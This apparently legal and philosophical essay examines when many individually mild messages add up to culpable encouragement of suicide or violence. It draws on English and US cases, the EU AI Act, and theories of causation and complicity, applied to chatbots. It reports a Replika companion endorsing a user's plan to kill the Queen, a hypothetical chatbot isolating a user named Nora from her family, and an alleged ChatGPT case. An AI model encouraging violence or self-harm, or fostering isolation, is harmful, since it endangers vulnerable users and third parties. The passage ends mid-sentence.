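Some crimes in English law require more than one act. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, and harassment includes causing someone alarm or distress. When there is one victim, the conduct must happen on at least two occasions, and it can consist entirely of speech. The harasser doesn't have to want to cause distress, as long as a reasonable person with the same information would have realised that the conduct amounted to harassment. Repetition is the main thing that makes separate incidents a course of conduct, but courts also look for a connection between them, so two unrelated quarrels several months apart may not count.

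Under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, a person commits the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour by repeatedly or continuously controlling or coercing a partner, former partner or relative, if this has a serious effect on the victim. The victim must either have feared violence at least twice or have suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted daily life. The abuser must also have known, or ought to have known, that the behaviour would have such an effect. Parliament created the offence because much domestic abuse consists of acts that look minor or even caring in isolation, such as checking a partner's phone, looking after the money or discouraging a friendship.

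Both offences punish the abuse itself. If the victim kills herself, prosecutors who want to hold the abuser responsible for her death must still prove manslaughter, which raises the problem of causation again. In *R v D* (2006), where a woman had killed herself after years of abuse by her husband, the Court of Appeal held that psychological harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness was not bodily harm, so it could not support the manslaughter charge. But the court suggested that a charge might succeed if a physical assault at the end of a long course of abuse had triggered the suicide, a view close to the reasoning about Carter's phone call.

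The 2015 offence let prosecutors charge the whole pattern as one crime. In 2017, Nicholas Allen pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of his former partner, Justene Reece, who had killed herself after he stalked her for months. She left a note saying she had run out of fight. The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Because Allen pleaded guilty, as Inyoung You did, a jury never had to decide whether his campaign against Reece had caused her death.

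Ryan Wellings was tried for manslaughter after his partner, Kiena Dawes, killed herself in July 2022 and left a note accusing him of killing her. According to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to the verdict in the trial of Ryan Wellings* (2025), he was the first defendant to face a jury for the unlawful killing of a partner who took her own life after domestic abuse. The defence pointed out that Dawes had thought about suicide and attempted it both before and after she met him. In January 2025 the jury convicted Wellings of assault and of controlling and coercive behaviour over two and a half years, but acquitted him of manslaughter.

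English juries don't give reasons, and this one may have had doubts about other elements of manslaughter. Still, the two verdicts are consistent. The jury was sure that the abuse formed a pattern and had seriously affected Dawes's life, but not sure of everything needed to make her death a crime. The judge, Robert Altham, told Wellings that he had repeatedly told Dawes she may as well kill herself, knowing about her earlier attempts (STV News' *Six and a half years for abusive 'monster'*). But Altham had to sentence Wellings on the basis that he had no "criminal responsibility" for her death (LBC's *Ex-boyfriend of Kiena Dawes jailed for six-and-a-half years*). Four of the six and a half years were for the coercive behaviour.

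The cases of Allen, Wellings and You are a small sample. Wellings was the only one in which a jury considered the question of accumulated abuse and death, and the prosecution lost.

### Punishing encouragement when nobody dies

The law can also drop the causation requirement altogether. Section 2 of the *Suicide Act 1961*, which applies in England and Wales, makes it a crime to do something "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide with the intention of encouraging or assisting it, even if nobody dies or attempts suicide. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the Director of Public Prosecutions must approve every prosecution.

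Parliament rewrote the offence of encouraging suicide in 2009 and added that an "act" includes a course of conduct. Prosecutors can therefore present weeks of messages as a single act of encouragement, even if no message would be criminal on its own. Threats and other pressure also count as encouragement. A warm message and a cruel one can belong to the same act if the sender intends both to bring about a suicide.

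This would have changed the outcome for some of the people in the previous section. The First Amendment kept Minnesota from punishing William Melchert-Dinkel for encouraging Nadia Kajouji. England has no equivalent rule, and he plainly wanted her to die. Carter's two weeks of texts would probably qualify as well, regardless of what she said on the phone. Inyoung You's case is less clear. She told Urtula to kill himself far more often than Carter told Roy, but her panic on the last morning suggests that she may not have meant it.

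Section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which came into force in January 2024, extended the same approach to serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years. It treats a course of conduct as one act. It also counts several acts of self-harm as serious self-harm if together they reach the threshold, even if none would alone.

Tyler Webb, the first person charged under section 184, met a vulnerable woman in an online forum about mental health. Over a messaging app, he repeatedly told her to injure herself and later to kill herself while he watched on a video call. She survived and went to the police. Webb admitted encouraging self-harm and suicide. The court sentenced him to nine years and four months, including eight years and two months for encouraging suicide, and ordered him to begin the term in hospital because of his mental illness.

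The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution* explains how prosecutors proved the defendant's intention. He found the woman in a place where people discussed their difficulties, so he knew she was vulnerable. She hurt herself at his request the first time they spoke, so he knew she would do what he asked. After watching her attempt suicide, he urged her to try again, which ruled out the excuse of fantasy or role play. The earlier events showed what the later ones meant, much as Carter's texts did in her case.

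Webb received a much heavier sentence than Carter or You, although his victim lived. The comparison is rough because the countries and charges differ, but it shows how much intention can matter. Requiring prosecutors to show intention also protects people who talk about self-harm for good reasons. In March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed a bill to widen the self-harm offence, a minister cited this requirement in response to concerns about therapists (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). The requirement also makes the offence very hard to apply to a chatbot.

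### Did 26 months of letters create the will to offend?

The US Supreme Court also considered slow persuasion in *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), but there the person on trial was the one being persuaded. In 1984, Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, legally ordered two magazines containing photographs of naked boys. Congress soon changed the law. Postal inspectors then found his name on the seller's mailing list and decided to see if he would break the new law.

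From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to Jacobson under the names of five invented organisations and a fictitious pen pal. The early letters didn't offer him anything illegal. Some contained questionnaires about his sexual interests, and others came from supposed campaigners against censorship, who told him that people like him had a right to read what they wanted. The inspector who played the pen pal used "mirroring", reflecting whatever interests the other person expressed. When the government offered Jacobson illegal material in 1987, he ordered some, and a jury convicted him of receiving it through the mail.

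Jacobson argued entrapment, which in federal law applies when the government induces a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four. Justice White wrote for the majority that by the time he placed his order, Jacobson had been the target of "26 months of repeated mailings and communications". Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. His willingness after 26 months could not prove this, because the mailings might have produced it.

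The Court held that the government had failed to prove his willingness was independent of the letters, not that the letters had created it. Prosecutors in You's case would have had the opposite task, proving beyond reasonable doubt that her messages had destroyed Urtula's will to live. When nobody can be sure what a long series of messages did to someone, the burden of proof may decide the case.

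Justice O'Connor wrote in dissent that the majority should have asked whether Jacobson was willing when the government first invited him to commit a crime. She did not count the questionnaires and political letters as invitations, and he had accepted both times the government offered him illegal material. The majority answered, in effect, that early letters can change a person's attitudes without mentioning the crime, so a court that starts with the invitation will miss much of the influence.

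The entrapment defense excuses the person who gave in but does not punish the persuader, and it doesn't cover persuasion by a private person. Still, *Jacobson* shows that a court can examine a long series of individually mild messages and ask what the recipient was like before they started. The court could consider the messages together because of their possible effect on his will, without having to find that the inspectors who sent them acted with malice.

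### Accumulated harm in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

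Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory explanation, adds that significant harm includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". This wording is useful for addressing cumulative encouragement, but a recital only guides interpretation of the law and does not itself create a prohibition. The phrase also comes in a passage about exploiting vulnerable people, so it is less certain to apply to manipulation in general. It covers the accumulation of harm without stating that many harmless replies can together make one manipulative technique, though a court could easily take that further step.

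The recital is clearer that neither the company that provides an AI system nor the organisation that uses it needs to have intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. It makes an allowance for distortions caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. But Article 5 itself refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, so purpose still matters to some extent, and a company could argue that its chatbot's warmth was never a technique for anything. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't contain the word "purposefully", so it may suit a case like Nora's better, if losing her job and her home counts as a "specific social or economic situation".

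### Which rules could fit a speaker with no intent?

| Rule | What joins the acts together | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter, as charged in *You* | Combined effect on the victim's will, within a relationship | Wanton or reckless |
| Harassment | Repetition | Knew or ought to have known |
| Controlling or coercive behaviour | Repetition, serious effect and a close relationship | Knew or ought to have known |
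| Encouraging suicide or serious self-harm | Intention | Intention |
| Entrapment, as in *Jacobson* | Possible effect on the target's willingness | No malice needed on the persuader's side |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Effect on behaviour, and harm that may build up | No intention to cause harm needed |

The English encouragement offences best cover conversations like Nora's, but they are also the hardest to apply to a chatbot. Forbes Solicitors' article on the Webb case, *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025), raises the possibility in its subtitle that an AI chatbot will be next. Under present law it will not be, unless a person deliberately uses one to encourage self-harm or suicide.

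The company behind the chatbot may have a further defence. Under section 184, a provider of an internet service does not count as the sender of the messages that pass through it. This rule suits a company that carries other people's words, but less clearly suits one whose own software composes them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will replace section 184 with a broader offence once the government brings the change into force. Its narrower exemption protects a provider from liability "by reason only of" providing the service. A company that trained the model has done more than that, but prosecutors would still have to prove intention.

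Harassment has a more suitable mental element, and an English court has already considered whether automated letters can amount to it. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading* (2009), a former customer sued over months of automated bills and threatening letters for money she did not owe. The company argued that people take computer-generated letters less seriously than letters from a person. The Court of Appeal let her claim go ahead and pointed out that people had programmed the computer. But harassment has to be oppressive, and Nora finds her chatbot comforting. Coercive control has the same problem, and it also requires a partner, former partner or relative. The chatbot helps to isolate her at turns 4 and 7, as a controlling partner might, but she experiences this as kindness.

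The remaining rules depend mainly on effect. The AI Act can apply without an intention to harm, and the approach in *Jacobson* could be borrowed to examine a conversation, even though entrapment itself would not apply. Someone reviewing Nora's chat would compare what she was inclined to do before the chatbot replied with what she was inclined to do at the end. The disagreement between White and O'Connor matters here because it concerns when the comparison should start. Starting at turn 1 takes in everything the chatbot did to make dying seem reasonable, but if the comparison starts only when the chatbot first speaks in favour of the act, Nora may appear to have already made up her mind.

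## When are words that lead to violence against others punishable?

In the suicide cases against Michelle Carter and Inyoung You, the person who was encouraged was also the person who died. When a listener attacks someone else, the victim had no part in the decision and has usually never seen the conversation. Because attacking another person is a crime, someone who urged the attack can share the guilt as an accomplice, and prosecutors don't have to show that the words overpowered the attacker's will, a difficulty they faced with Carter and You.

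The First Amendment protects most political arguments for violence, such as calls for revolution or defenses of a riot. American courts therefore distinguish advocacy, which means arguing that violence or lawbreaking is right or necessary, from words that help bring about a particular crime.

### What counts as incitement

The test for advocacy comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally where hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. In a speech there, he said that if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

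The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law punished mere advocacy. A state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. The test has three parts:

- **Intent.** The speaker must be trying to bring about the crime. Carelessness about how listeners might react is not enough.
- **Likelihood.** The words must be likely to work, which depends on who is listening. A remark that gets a laugh at dinner could be dangerous in front of an armed crowd.
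- **Imminence.** The crime must be about to happen.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strict the last part is. In May 1970, during an antiwar protest at Indiana University, 100 to 150 demonstrators blocked a street until the sheriff and his deputies moved them to the kerb. Gregory Hess, standing beside the road, said loudly that they would take the street "later", or possibly "again". The sheriff arrested him. Indiana's courts upheld his conviction for disorderly conduct, finding that he had meant to stir up the crowd and was likely to succeed.

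The Supreme Court disagreed. It said that Hess had at worst advocated "illegal action at some indefinite future time" and had not addressed his words to any particular person or group. Justice Rehnquist and two colleagues dissented, arguing that a loud remark to a crowd that had just clashed with the police could easily mean more or less immediate action.

The imminence requirement makes sense for speech to crowds. A crowd can turn violent in seconds, before anyone can argue back or the police can step in. If the violence is weeks away, other people have time to answer the speaker. Justice Brandeis gave this reason in a separate opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927), writing that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, as long as there is time for it.

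This reasoning fits months of private conversation badly, because nobody else hears the speaker and can respond. Extra time may even help the speaker, who learns the listener's doubts and can address each one as it comes up. By turn 7 of her invented conversation, Nora's chatbot had helped her avoid her sister and a friend, the people most likely to argue back. The imminence rule would also lead a court to focus on the last few messages before an attack, much as the judge in Carter's case focused on one phone call.

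The imminence requirement still has some merit. Plenty of people spend months telling a friend how much they hate their boss and never hurt him, and the friend who agrees with them shouldn't risk prison. If courts dropped the requirement for private talk, they would need another way to protect that friend.

### Crimes that don't have to be imminent

Speakers can be punished for solicitation or for aiding and abetting, two older grounds of liability that don't require the violence to be imminent. Solicitation means urging someone to commit a particular crime, with the purpose that they commit it. The offence is complete once the speaker has made the request, even if the listener refuses. A man who asks a killer in January to carry out a murder in June can't use the delay as a defence. Aiding and abetting means helping or encouraging a crime that someone else goes on to commit.

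Both routes depend on how closely the words relate to a specific crime. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a speaker at protest seminars had attacked the tax laws in general and also helped people with false tax returns. The appeals court held that the jury had to consider his free-speech defence for some of the general talk, but not for the charges about the returns.

The word "encourage" can be ambiguous. A federal law makes it a crime to encourage or induce illegal immigration. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the ordinary meaning of those words might cover general encouragement that the Constitution protects, so it gave them their narrower criminal-law meaning. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen*, the law now covers only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to be illegal. That reading would have done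 little to save Minnesota's ban on encouraging suicide, because criminal solicitation requires a crime and suicide was not one.

Gradual encouragement can fairly easily meet the requirement that the words encourage a specific crime, since the listener may describe the plan himself. The purpose requirement is harder to meet, because someone who keeps agreeing with an angry friend may want only to keep the friendship.

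### A publisher that admitted its intent

In Maryland on March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to get the $2 million that Trevor had received in a legal settlement. Perry had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that he had ordered by post from Paladin Press more than a year earlier. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

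Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever the facts were, so for the purposes of that argument it conceded almost everything else. It accepted that:

- it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals
- it had intended and known that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire
- it had in fact assisted Perry.

Paladin did not concede that it knew anything about Perry or his plans. The families accepted that it also sold the book to crime writers, police officers and people who only fantasised about crime.

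In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had ruled for Paladin because, in his view, its manual taught murder without inciting it. The appeals court held that *Brandenburg* protects the abstract teaching that violence is justified, which is very different from teaching someone how to commit a murder. Imminence matters when the state restricts advocacy, but Paladin was accused of assisting the killings, so the long gap between the sale and the killings was not a defense.

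The court was more careful about intent. It thought the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher from liability if it merely knew, or could have foreseen, that a reader would misuse a book, because otherwise anyone who addresses a large audience would be at risk. But Paladin had conceded that it intended the misuse, and the court did not let it claim later that "intended" meant only that it expected some criminals to buy the book. Even without the concession, a jury could have inferred intent from the book's stated purpose, its promotion of murder, how Paladin advertised it and the lack of any believable lawful use.

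*Hit Man* also encouraged its readers. The court described how the text dealt with each thing that might hold a reader back, including guilt, respect for life and fear of arrest, until nothing seemed to stand in the reader's way. This is close to cumulative encouragement, and the judges thought a jury could find that it had emboldened Perry. They didn't decide whether promoting murder would be punishable by itself, but they said it could serve as evidence of what Paladin intended. The judge in Carter's case mostly used Carter's texts for the same purpose, as evidence of her intent.

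McHugh (2026) points out in *When The AI Says To Kill* that the manual could not speak to its readers directly or adapt to their personalities. A chatbot can do both, so it could respond to one person's doubts, while the book could address only the doubts its writer anticipated. But a company selling a general-purpose chatbot is in a much better position than Paladin on intent, because it can point to an enormous number of lawful uses and has made no such concession.

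The appeals court called the case "unique in the law" and sent it back for trial, but Paladin settled in May 1999, shortly before the trial was due to begin. It agreed to pay the families several million dollars, withdraw the book and give money to two charities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of ‘Hit Man’ Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*. One of Paladin's lawyers suggested that the insurers were nervous about facing a jury a month after the Columbine school shooting. In a statement quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999), Paladin said that its insurer made the decision to settle and that Paladin had no say.

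*Rice* therefore established that such a claim could go to trial, but not that Paladin was liable. The decision hasn't led to many other such claims. A Louisiana court cited it when it allowed a shooting victim to sue Oliver Stone over his film *Natural Born Killers*, but the courts later dismissed that suit.

### Watching is not encouraging

English law has no *Brandenburg* test, but it does limit who counts as an accomplice. In *R v Clarkson* (1971), soldiers stood and watched while other men raped a woman in a barracks. The appeal court quashed the onlookers' convictions, holding that choosing to stay and doing nothing to help her was not enough. Prosecutors had to prove that the onlookers meant to encourage the rapists and actually did so.

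That result is uncomfortable because an audience can easily embolden an attacker. The court accepted that presence might be evidence of encouragement, but would not automatically treat it as encouragement. The rule doesn't transfer neatly to chatbots, because a chatbot normally answers whatever the user writes. It is never merely present, so the issue is whether its answers favour the crime.

Someone who actively encourages a crime can be guilty in England even if nobody commits it. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person is guilty if they do something capable of encouraging an offence and either intend to encourage it or believe both that it will happen and that their act will encourage it. As in the Suicide Act, an act can be a course of conduct. But a court can't convict a person who went along with a friend's violent talk while honestly believing it was fantasy.

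### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen, and he surrendered when the officer challenged him. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, to making threats to kill and to having an offensive weapon. In *R v Chail* (Hilliard, 2023), the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him.

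Chail had joined Replika, an app on which people create artificial companions, on December 2. He called his companion Sarai, and within three days had told it that he was an assassin. On December 17 he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Hilliard's account of their messages includes these exchanges:

| December 2021 | What Chail wrote | What the chatbot replied |
|---|---|---|
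| 11th | He would probably die once he had achieved his purpose. | It wanted to prevent that, and his purpose was to live. |
| 13th | Was he mad, delusional or insecure? | It did not think so. |
| 18th and 19th | Did it love him only because of its programming? | It was a robot "through and through", but a day later it said that their love was real. |
| 22nd | Could he go after his target earlier than planned? | That would be all right. |
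| 24th | He would die the next day. | It would never let that happen, but they would be united in death. |

The reply on December 22 is the plainest encouragement, and the messages of the previous weeks make it much worse. Someone who saw only that exchange might take it for part of a game. The replies about dying are mixed. Chail told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai in the afterlife was quite a big motive, so the chatbot's agreement on the 24th supported one of his reasons for going. Yet he told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered the chatbot telling him earlier that month that his purpose was to live. He said this two months later, while a patient in a secure hospital, but Hilliard accepted it. In the exchanges Hilliard recounted, the chatbot objected to Chail dying but never to his plan to kill the Queen.

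The three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail had been. Dr Hafferty and Dr Brown, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he was psychotic, meaning he had lost touch with reality. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that Chail was lonely, angry and mildly or moderately depressed, and that he knew he was talking to software.

Brown and Blackwood disagreed less about the chatbot's possible effect. Brown thought that Chail's loneliness and depression would have made him especially vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given him. Blackwood thought that its supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Neither attributed the plan to the chatbot. Its influence would have been hard to isolate, because Chail had described hearing a female voice since childhood and believed that this voice and the app were the same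 person.

Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day and that his belief that an angel was speaking through the app was a delusion. But early in 2021, before he became ill, Chail already had the idea of killing the Queen, and he bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika. Unlike in *Jacobson*, there is fairly clear evidence of what he was inclined to do before the persuasion began. The idea didn't come from the chatbot, though the chatbot may have strengthened his resolve.

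The judge concluded that Chail's responsibility was "still significant" and sentenced him to nine years in custody, with a further five years on licence. He ordered that Chail stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison. He took roughly a sixth off each part of the sentence for mental disorder, but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement and no finding about how much difference it had made. He treated Sarai mainly as a sign of how far Chail had lost touch with reality.

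At a sentencing hearing, the court decides what the defendant deserves, so this was a reasonable way to deal with the evidence. It also meant that nobody was tried for the encouragement, and the court had no reason to examine why the app answered as it did or what the company behind it knew. If a human friend had sent the same messages, prosecutors would have wanted to know whether the friend believed that Chail was serious.

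### How violence differs from suicide

A killer's free choice makes him guilty, but it doesn't clear the person who urged him on, since an accomplice is by definition someone who contributes to another person's crime. To convict the accomplice, prosecutors don't have to prove that the killer would have held back without the encouragement. In suicide cases, by contrast, the person's free choice may end the encourager's responsibility, as it could have in Carter's case if the court had not found that she overpowered Conrad Roy's will.

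The main victim of an attack is the person attacked, who can't answer the encourager or end the conversation. Defenders of William Melchert-Dinkel's right to speak could say that he was offering comfort to people who wanted to die, but that defense doesn't apply to encouraging murder, because a murder victim didn't want to die. The listener may be wronged too, if the encourager has exploited his illness or loneliness, and one case can involve both wrongs. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged Stein-Erik Soelberg to kill his mother and then himself.

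Speech in favour of violence gets less protection than speech in favour of suicide once it is aimed at a particular crime. In the United States, a person who purposely urges a specific murder has no First Amendment defence, whereas Minnesota could not punish Melchert-Dinkel for encouraging Nadia Kajouji. But a speaker who is only reckless may be more likely to be punished for encouraging suicide than for encouraging violence. Massachusetts convicted Carter without having to prove that she wanted Roy to die. Incitement and solicitation both require purpose, and *Rice* suggests that even knowledge may not be enough for aiding and abetting when the words go to a large audience. Someone who spends months agreeing with a violent man, without caring whether he acts, could therefore escape liability for incitement, solicitation, and aiding and abetting.

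## Can acceptable replies add up to a wrong when the listener makes the final choice?

The cases of Michelle Carter, Inyoung You and Ryan Wellings shared two difficulties. The person who died made the last decision, and, apart from Carter's final command, nobody could say which message had made the difference. Philosophers have worked on both difficulties, but mostly separately. They treat the last decision as a problem about causation and complicity, and the build-up of small acts as a puzzle about harms such as pollution and torture.

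### Does a free choice break the chain?

The best-known statement of the rule about intervening choices is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wrote that a "free, deliberate and informed" act by another person "negatives causal connection", meaning it cancels the link between whatever came before and the harm. Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) illustrates the rule with a man who lights the fuse of a bomb outside a house. The wind blows the fuse out, and a passing arsonist relights it. Without the first man there would have been no bomb, but under the rule only the arsonist caused the resulting death.

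The rule is attractive because it treats adults as responsible for what they do, but it is less convincing as an account of causes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied in "Causing Voluntary Actions" (1966) that one person can cause another's voluntary act. On his view, the more predictable a response is, the less it breaks the causal link to the person who prompted it. A driver who turns left because a stranger gave her directions has acted freely, but the stranger's directions still explain why she turned left.

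Kaiserman tries to keep what is right in the rule. He thinks that when lawyers ask whether an act broke the chain of causation, they are asking whether the earlier person left the later one any reasonable alternative. Someone who injures a stranger under threat of death has no reasonable alternative, so whoever made the threat caused the injury. Someone who accepts a knife and then decides to use it has plenty of alternatives, so the person who supplied the knife only contributed. Shakespeare's Iago, who drives Othello to murder with lies about his wife, falls between the two. Readers disagree about whether Iago caused the murder or only contributed to it because they disagree about what else Othello could reasonably have done.

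On this account, the listener's free choice means the speaker isn't the whole cause of what happens, but he can still be one of the causes.

### Acting through someone else

When the harm is violence, a person who contributes in this way is called an accomplice. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices change the world as much as the main wrongdoers do, but do so through them. A woman who pays a hitman to kill her enemy has caused the death but hasn't killed anyone, because the hitman did the killing and is fully responsible for it. He could have changed his mind after she hired him, but Gardner thinks this possibility no more breaks the causal link than a possible change in the wind does after someone throws a ball.

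Gardner also deals with the excuse that the other person would have gone ahead anyway. Someone who eggs on a kidnapper is complicit if the talk encourages the kidnapper, even if he didn't need encouragement. Gardner compares this excuse to an arms dealer's claim that somebody else would sell the weapons if he didn't. That could justify the sale only if the dealer made it to prevent the other sales, and that wasn't his purpose. A man who fed a friend's anger for months can't clear himself by saying that the friend would have found agreement elsewhere, unless he kept talking in order to keep the friend away from worse company.

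This account is hard to apply to suicide, because an accomplice is someone who helps a wrongdoer, and few people would call someone who dies in despair a wrongdoer.

### Full blame for a free act

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that a person can deserve full blame for what somebody else freely does. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead but does nothing worse than tell the truth. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, whose death Omar believes was an accident. He also knows Omar well enough to judge that there is an 80% chance Omar will kill Mouzone if he learns the truth. Stringer tells him. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he kills Mouzone.

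Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80% chance of killing him. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a movement of his own body, intends it to lead to Mouzone's death, and foresees roughly how it will. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame for the killing in both. Omar is also fully to blame, because one person's blame doesn't reduce another's.

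One objection is that people are less reliable than guns. Omar might have noticed a police car outside Mouzone's house and gone home. Blomberg answers that reliability matters only because it helps a person foresee what will happen, and someone who knows the listener well may be able to foresee it anyway. He borrows an extreme case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a supremely intelligent being designs an embryo so that the adult will perform a particular act thirty years later. Blomberg thinks the designer is to blame if that act is a murder, despite the delay. Inyoung You's lawyers argued that a legal cause must be close in time to the death. If Blomberg is right, closeness is at most evidence of what the speaker could foresee. He accepts, though, that courts, which judge from outside and after the event, may have good practical reasons for a stricter rule.

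The argument is persuasive when the speaker intends the harm. What Stringer said was true, and Omar arguably had a right to know it, so a sender can be heavily to blame for a message that is acceptable in itself, because of what the sender knew and wanted. The argument supports much less when the speaker doesn't intend the harm. Blomberg thinks a reckless or negligent speaker can also be partly to blame for another person's free act, but he doesn't work out how much.

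His victim also wanted to live. If an adult of sound mind freely decides to die, it isn't obvious that someone who supported her has wronged her. In a suicide case, the listener's freedom may therefore amount to consent as well as break the causal chain. Blomberg gives good reasons to doubt that it breaks the chain, but he doesn't address consent. The Massachusetts court seems to have had something like consent in mind when it exempted conversations with terminally ill adults from its ruling against Carter.

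### How free is a depressed or dependent listener?

In 1989 the English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams described when responsibility passes from an earlier person to someone who acts later. In the passage Blomberg quotes, the later person must be old enough to be held responsible, be of sound mind, know fully what he is doing, and not be acting under pressure or stress that the earlier person caused. Depression, delusion, youth and dependence can each undermine at least one of these conditions.

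A depressed person usually understands what death is and can give reasons for wanting it, so her mind is not plainly unsound. But she is often relying on claims that are probably false, such as that nobody would miss her or that she will never feel better. Boult argues in *Epistemic Complicity* that people can be complicit in another person's failures of belief, and a friend who hears such claims and builds on them fits that description well. Still, it would be wrong to treat depressed people as incapable of choosing, since we mostly accept their decisions to leave jobs or end marriages as their own.

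Delusion affects responsibility more because it can change what a person thinks he is doing, but it does not always remove responsibility altogether, as Jaswant Singh Chail's sentence showed.

Youth is also a matter of degree, and whether someone has turned 18 is a poor guide to it. Conrad Roy was 18, and Carter was 17. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, younger or emotionally unstable people are less responsible for joining in when, for example, older members or leaders of a group manipulate them.

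Dependence differs from illness and youth because the speaker may have created it. A companion who has talked to a depressed man every night for six months may be the reason he no longer turns to anyone else. Williams's condition about pressure is relevant here, because a speaker who has made a listener dependent can hardly claim that the listener chose independently.

None of this automatically makes the speaker blameworthy. If he has no reason to suspect that the listener is ill, the illness may explain why his words had such an effect, but it doesn't make them any worse. Since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among people, finding that an attacker was too ill to be responsible doesn't transfer his blame to whoever encouraged him.

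Treating freedom as a matter of degree also removes the oddity in Carter's case, where Roy counted as free when he began his attempt but not when he returned to the truck. More plausibly, he was less than fully free all day, and Carter's order reduced his freedom further.

### The harmless torturers

Even if the listener's choice doesn't clear the speaker of blame, each reply may have done very little. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two cases in which each contribution is too small to notice. In the first, a thousand torturers each have one victim, and every day each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. In the second, each torturer turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's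 pain noticeably worse, and each can say that he has harmed nobody.

That defence is absurd, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, shows that it follows from three claims that all look reasonable:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on the difference that this one act makes, given what everyone else does.
- The act must lead to harm that somebody experiences.
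- In some situations many acts together cause such harm, though adding one more never makes a difference that anyone can feel.

If all three are true, the torturers in the second arrangement do nothing wrong. Parfit rejected the claim that only the effects of the single act count. He wrote that an act can be wrong because it is "one of a set of acts that together harm ...". Petersson notes in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit's main support was a different kind of case, in which there is more than enough to cause the harm, such as two assassins whose bullets hit the same man at the same moment. Critics have asked why belonging to a set should make an individual act wrong. Spiekermann suggests that people have to consider in advance what their acts could do in combination with other possible acts.

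Encouragement by a single speaker is easier to judge than the second arrangement, the source of Parfit's puzzle, in which many people each act once on any given victim. In a conversation, one speaker acts many times on one listener, as in the first arrangement, where nobody hesitates to blame the torturers. Spiekermann makes a similar point about driving for pleasure. The emissions from one short trip may be too small to matter, but we can judge a driver's total over a year.

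The comparison isn't perfect. A torturer knows from the first turn of the switch what the result will be, and he has no innocent reason to turn it, whereas there is usually a very good reason for a kind reply to someone in despair. Turns of the switch also add up steadily, but a reply that calms a person on Monday may help to convince her on Friday. A speaker can't defend himself by saying that each reply made little difference, but anyone who objects to a long series of kind replies still has to say what was wrong with it.

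### Responsibility in degrees

The criminal law deals badly with small contributions because a person either is an accomplice or isn't. Kaiserman mentions an English appeal where the judges said in passing that a person who hears of a man's plan to kill his wife and answers "oh goody" could be guilty of murder. He also cites a survey in England in which nearly 80% of people thought murder charges were inappropriate for those who help or encourage a killer. He proposes replacing accomplice liability with new crimes of contributing to a harm that carry longer sentences for larger contributions.

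He measures a contribution by how close it came to being enough on its own. One takes the probability of the harm given that cause, and divides it by the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes involved:

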